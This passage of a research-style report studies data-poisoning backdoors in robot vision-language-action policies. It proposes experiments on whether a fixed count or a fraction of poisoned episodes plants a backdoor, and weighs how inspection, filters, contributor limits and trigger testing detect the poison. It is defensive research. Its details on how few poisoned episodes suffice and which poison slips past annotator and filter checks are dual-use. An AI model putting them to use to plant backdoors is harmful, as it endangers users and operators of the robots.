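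Curators can prevent this by defining the groups themselves. *REKI* combines datasets from the same source before weighting them. Black and colleagues weight combinations of task and robot, which helps only if the curator, not the uploader, decides what counts as a new task. *MaD-Mix* (2026), which concerns models that read images and text, weights each domain and then draws from its datasets in proportion to their size, so every sample in a domain has the same amplification factor, whoever contributed it.

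Such groups seem to reduce performance little. Sima and colleagues achieved their entire improvement over proportional sampling with seven domains defined by robot and task, though they did not compare these with finer groups. Their penalty on concentrated weights even improved the policy. Without it, nearly all the weight went to one domain, and success fell from 76.2% to 73.8% on average and from 68.5% to 48.7% on the worst domain.

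## How to test count against fraction, and what each means for data checks

A simulated experiment could measure the scaling exponent, because a simulator can supply enough clean episodes. It could follow the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, who varied the poison count and the amount of clean data independently, repeated each setting several times and tested phrases that only resembled the trigger. A robot version also has to vary the training length, the source of the clean data and the dataset weights, because each could change the exponent.

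### Pools and training runs

The pool could combine a target set, with 500 clean episodes from one simulated arm plus the poisoned ones, and an added set of 500, 9,500 or 99,500 clean episodes, for a clean total of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. LIBERO's four suites contain only 2,000 demonstrations, so scripts or an already trained policy would have to generate the rest. The experimenters can reuse published attacks, ideally one that forces a single action and one that redirects a whole task, since the two may have different exponents.

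The added set needs two versions, one from the attacked arm with similar tasks and objects, and one from a different robot with different cameras and a different action scale. Comparing them would show whether only clean episodes from the attacked arm weaken a backdoor.

The test should also set training length in two ways. In fixed-step runs, every policy trains for the same number of steps, say 15,000. In fixed-pass runs, the number of steps grows with the pool, to 150,000 and then 1.5 million. The batch size should stay the same throughout, and the learning-rate schedule should stretch to fit the run. The poison should also be spread evenly through training, because when Souly and colleagues let the learning rate fall steadily, poisoned samples at the end of training had almost no effect.

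Every run should start from the same checkpoint. In the Llama experiments, 20 poisoned samples planted a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not when they came after the clean examples. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference. Bühler and Schutera added their poison to a policy that had already trained on the clean episodes for 100,000 steps, so their threshold may differ from that of a policy trained on clean and poisoned episodes together from the start.

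Finally, the two datasets should get either equal weights or weights proportional to their size. The table shows the exponents to expect if the number of exposures alone determines whether a backdoor forms.

| Weights | Training length | Expected exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | fixed steps | 1 |
| Proportional | fixed passes | 0 |
| Equal | fixed steps | 0 |
| Equal | fixed passes | −1 |

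If the attack depends on the number of distinct poisoned recordings, the exponent should be near 0 in every row. The bottom row tests this best, because exposure arithmetic predicts that the attack needs a hundredth as many poisoned episodes when the pool is a hundred times larger. If the required count doesn't fall at all, too little repetition was not what limited the attack. Interference from clean data would instead push the same-arm exponents above the table's values and leave the other-arm exponents close to them.

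### From success rates to an exponent

For each setting, the experimenters look for k₅₀, the poison count at which half of the triggered trials succeed. Success usually changes fastest with dose around that point, so it is easier to locate than the count for 90%, which some attacks never reach. A standard curve for such data is

attack success rate = 1 / (1 + (k₅₀/k)ʰ)

where h sets how steeply success rises with the poison count k. Zhou and colleagues' whole-task attack succeeded in 22.9% of runs with five poisoned episodes and 66.5% with ten, which gives a k₅₀ of about 8 and an h of about 2.7. The same curve predicts 99% at 50 episodes, where they measured 84.9%. Whole-task attacks therefore need an extra parameter for the ceiling, although adding one barely moves k₅₀.

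The exponent between a small pool and a large one is

a = log(k₅₀ in the large pool / k₅₀ in the small pool) / log(size of the large pool / size of the small pool)

If k₅₀ is 8 at 1,000 episodes, then a k₅₀ of 8 at 100,000 episodes gives an exponent of 0, 80 gives 0.5, and 800 gives 1. The 10,000-episode pool shows whether one exponent describes the whole range. One exponent might not be enough, because a trigger that also appears by accident in clean data could leave the count flat at first and then make it climb.

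The range of pool sizes limits how precisely the exponent can be estimated. If each k₅₀ could be off by a factor of two in either direction, their ratio could be off by a factor of four. Over a hundredfold range, the exponent could be off by log 4 / log 100, or about 0.3. Over a tenfold range it could be off by 0.6, too much to distinguish 0 from 0.5, and over the fourfold range of Pallakonda and colleagues' clean data it could be off by 1.

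### Seeds and controls

A success rate of 50% can mean that every trained policy responds to the trigger half the time, or that half of the policies always respond and the rest never do. *DropVLA*'s word trigger followed the second pattern, and running one policy more times can't reveal that. If a dose plants the backdoor in half of all training runs, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time, wrongly suggesting that the dose always works or never works. With five runs, the chance falls to about 6%. Souly and colleagues used five runs per setting for Llama. Each run should also use a different random choice of poisoned episodes, and the error bars should come from resampling whole training runs.

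Huang and colleagues tested each policy in 500 triggered rollouts, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points at a 50% success rate. With 100 rollouts the standard error would be five points, still small compared with the differences between training runs, so computing time is better used for more training runs than for more rollouts.

Five doses with five runs each make 25 policies per setting. The smallest pool has only two settings, because the two training lengths coincide there, as do the two weightings. Each larger pool has eight. The full grid therefore takes 450 policies for one attack, nearly three times the 161 that Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned. A first round with only the smallest and largest pools takes 250. The longest runs would be practical only with a small policy, so the experimenters would have to repeat a few settings with a large one.

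The most important control is an unpoisoned policy, trained on the same pool for the same time and then shown the trigger, because an unfamiliar word or object can disrupt a robot even without poisoning. The clean success rate should also come from this policy. Huang and colleagues instead took theirs from published evaluations, whose procedures may differ from their own.

Souly and colleagues' Llama results show why a poisoned model has to be compared with a clean model trained the same way. The original model scored 95% on an easy science test, and the model fine-tuned with poison scored 75%. Comparing only those two would suggest that the poison caused the drop, but the model fine-tuned without poison scored 50%.

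Testing with a near-miss trigger, such as a red cup in place of a blue one, shows whether the policy responds to the specific trigger or to anything unusual. A Llama model trained with 100 poisoned samples among 1,000 behaved normally on all prompts without a trigger and on 93% of those with a near miss. Without this control, an amount of poisoned data that only makes a policy erratic could be mistaken for one that creates a backdoor.

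### What random inspection can find

The exponent matters to a curator because it determines how many poisoned episodes there are to find. Suppose the curator inspects a share f of the episodes, chosen at random, and k of the episodes are poisoned. Each poisoned episode escapes with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a poisoned episode on sight. The table applies it to the LeRobot community collection of 22,900 episodes. The figure of 230 poisoned episodes is Bühler and Schutera's projection for a constant fraction, 3 is the count they measured, carried over unchanged, and 25 corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

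| Poisoned episodes | Chance of a find, inspecting 1.3% | Chance of a find, inspecting 10% | Share to inspect for a 95% chance | The same, if the inspector recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 95% | over 99.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 28% | 93% | 11% | 23% |
| 3 | 4% | 27% | 63% | impossible (87.5% at most) |

A curator needs to watch about 300 recordings if 230 episodes are poisoned, but about 14,500 to have the same chance of finding a poisoned one if there are only three. At 30 frames per second, the 300 recordings last less than an hour and a half and the 14,500 about 62 hours. Watching the entire collection would take about 98 hours, so a curator who worries about a constant count could reasonably check everything in a pool of this size.

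Random inspection becomes less practical as pools grow if the number of poisoned episodes needed for an attack grows more slowly than the pool. In a pool of N episodes with k poisoned, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes roughly 3N/k inspections when k is large. If the required poison count grows as Nᵃ, the inspections grow as N¹⁻ᵃ. If 1% of episodes are poisoned, about 300 random inspections are enough for any pool. If only three are poisoned, a pool of a million episodes needs about 632,000. Watching the whole million would take over 4,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

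Imperfect recognition does the most harm when there are few poisoned episodes. If the inspector recognises each one with probability d, f in the formula becomes f × d. When d is one half and 230 episodes are poisoned, the inspector can compensate by watching twice as many recordings. If only three are poisoned, an inspector who watches every recording still has a 12.5% chance of missing them all.

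### Whether people and filters recognise poison

No study in this literature seems to have measured how often people spot poisoned robot recordings. The nearest evidence comes from images and text. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had been told what triggers typically look like tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five and did no better than chance. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 people did the same task with text. Their accuracy ranged from below chance (20%) to 97.1%, depending on the trigger. Making the most easily spotted trigger sound more natural reduced accuracy from 97.1% to 44.1%.

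Both tests were easier than a curator's job in one respect, because participants knew that exactly one item in five was poisoned. A curator may watch thousands of clean recordings before a poisoned one appears.

Poisoned robot demonstrations probably vary just as widely in how visible they are. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes show a motionless scene for fifteen seconds with an instruction that begins with a strange word, which anyone who looked would likely notice. A viewer who reads the instruction would also easily notice an arm taking a cup when the instruction mentions a bowl. The dropped parts in Zhang and colleagues' poisoned recordings could pass for an operator's mistake. In Kalra and colleagues' racing data, only the mark in the image could reveal the poisoning.

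Large developers use human checks to find recording errors. *From Foundation to Application* (2026), which describes the data behind the robot model LingBot-VLA 2.0, reports filtering about 90,000 hours of robot recordings down to 50,000. In one step, the robot's recorded positions are drawn over the video, and annotators remove recordings where the two don't match. A backdoor demonstration that someone performed on a robot would pass, because its positions would match the video. Bühler and Schutera's episodes might also pass, since they repeat a genuine first frame and change only the commanded action. Comparing each command with the movement that follows would catch them.

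Automatic filters for bad demonstrations can be accurate. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares how each training sample would change the policy with how trusted samples with similar instructions and images would change it. Episodes that would change the policy in a different direction get low scores. In tests on four real-robot tasks, each with 100 episodes, 80 of them from skilled operators, the average of the share of poor episodes caught and the share of good ones kept was 95.6% at the best cutoff. Removing the flagged episodes raised the policies' average success rate from 35% to 67.5%.

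The 95.6% accuracy would not transfer directly to three poisoned episodes among 22,900. If the filter were that accurate on both kinds of episode, it would flag about 1,000 clean recordings along with the poisoned ones. A person would still have far fewer to watch than the 14,500 required by random inspection. But RoboDrop's automatic cutoff removes episodes only when the scores appear to form two groups, and three episodes are probably too few to form one. The filter also needs a trusted reference set, and it was tested on poor or corrupted demonstrations that made up at least 10% of the data, not on backdoors. It would probably keep Kalra and colleagues' recordings because their actions are correct.

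Filters designed to detect backdoors can fail even when a large share of the data is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two common methods, one that looks for unusual groups in a network's internal representation of the data and one that looks for unusual directions. With 10% of a standard image collection poisoned, the first method caught none of the poisoned images. The second ranked a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one 54.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The paper attributes the first method's failure to a fixed limit on group size and does not explain the second's.

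A filter also needs testing on unpoisoned data, where every removal is a mistake. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter for image-and-text data this way and found that requiring several warning signs to agree did not eliminate false alarms.

### Checks that still work when a few episodes are enough

Whether a limit on each contributor helps depends on the exponent. A limit of 50 episodes per person would force an attacker who needs 230 to open five accounts, which somebody might notice, but no practical limit would stop an attacker who needs only three. The sampling caps that some developers use reduce exposures to poisoned recordings but not the number of those recordings, so they help only if the attack depends on the number of exposures.

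Knowing who recorded each episode still helps, and Bühler and Schutera call for making dataset origin a primary concern. Watching one episode from each of the 377 people who contributed to the MolmoAct2 community data would catch anyone whose uploads are all poisoned, for about 1% of the effort of watching everything. It would have only a 3% chance of catching someone who mixed three poisoned episodes with a hundred clean ones. When a curator does find a poisoned episode, knowing who recorded it also lets them go straight to that person's other recordings.

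Targeted searches can help against the constant-count attack because it works best with a trigger that is rare in the clean data. In seconds, a program can list every word that appears in only a handful of instructions, or in only one contributor's. It can also find episodes in which the image never changes or the same action repeats throughout, which would catch all of Bühler and Schutera's poison. Rare objects are harder to screen for because hobbyists' tables have so many of them.

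Counting words across the pool may work better than judging each instruction by itself. Li and colleagues used a language model to check instructions for a trigger, and OpenVLA still completed the attacker's task in 54.67% of runs on average. Checking instructions one at a time doesn't show which words are rare in the training data.

Testing the trained policy avoids the sampling problem, because a working backdoor is equally easy to detect whether it came from three poisoned episodes or 230. If a trigger succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails in all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 57.5% success rate that Huang and colleagues measured on a physical arm, it would fail in all four of four trials only about 3% of the time. Testing a thousand suspicious words with four trials each would take 4,000 runs, which a simulator could handle.

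The trigger is hard to guess. The list of rare words and objects supplies candidates, but a test can miss the backdoor if the right object is in the wrong place, as happened when *DropVLA*'s visual trigger was moved to the centre of the image. A failed task also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. Retraining without the suspected contributor's recordings and repeating the test would show whether those recordings caused the behaviour, but this requires a second training run.

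Defences that operate while the robot runs don't depend on the poison count either. Zhang and colleagues used a program that removes suspicious background objects from the camera image. With the trigger present, the attack then worked in one of five trials, and the robot completed its normal task in all five. Retraining on clean data did much worse, and the robot never completed the task. With only five trials of the image-cleaning method, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The method also doesn't cover triggers in the instruction or on the objects the robot handles.

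Simple image processing is a weaker defence. Compressing the camera images lowered Huang and colleagues' target success rate from 86.4% to 75.2%, and blurring them lowered it to 72.6%. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small image region that controls the policy's behaviour, masks it, and reports fewer successful attacks without retraining. This method also covers only visual triggers.

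*TMT* gives three measures for judging a detector of this kind: the share of triggered runs it catches, how soon it reacts, and the share of normal runs in which it raises at least one false alarm. Even a low false alarm rate would stop a factory robot often. Zhang and colleagues' arm completed about 30 task cycles in ten minutes, so a detector with a false alarm in 1% of normal runs would stop the arm roughly every half hour.
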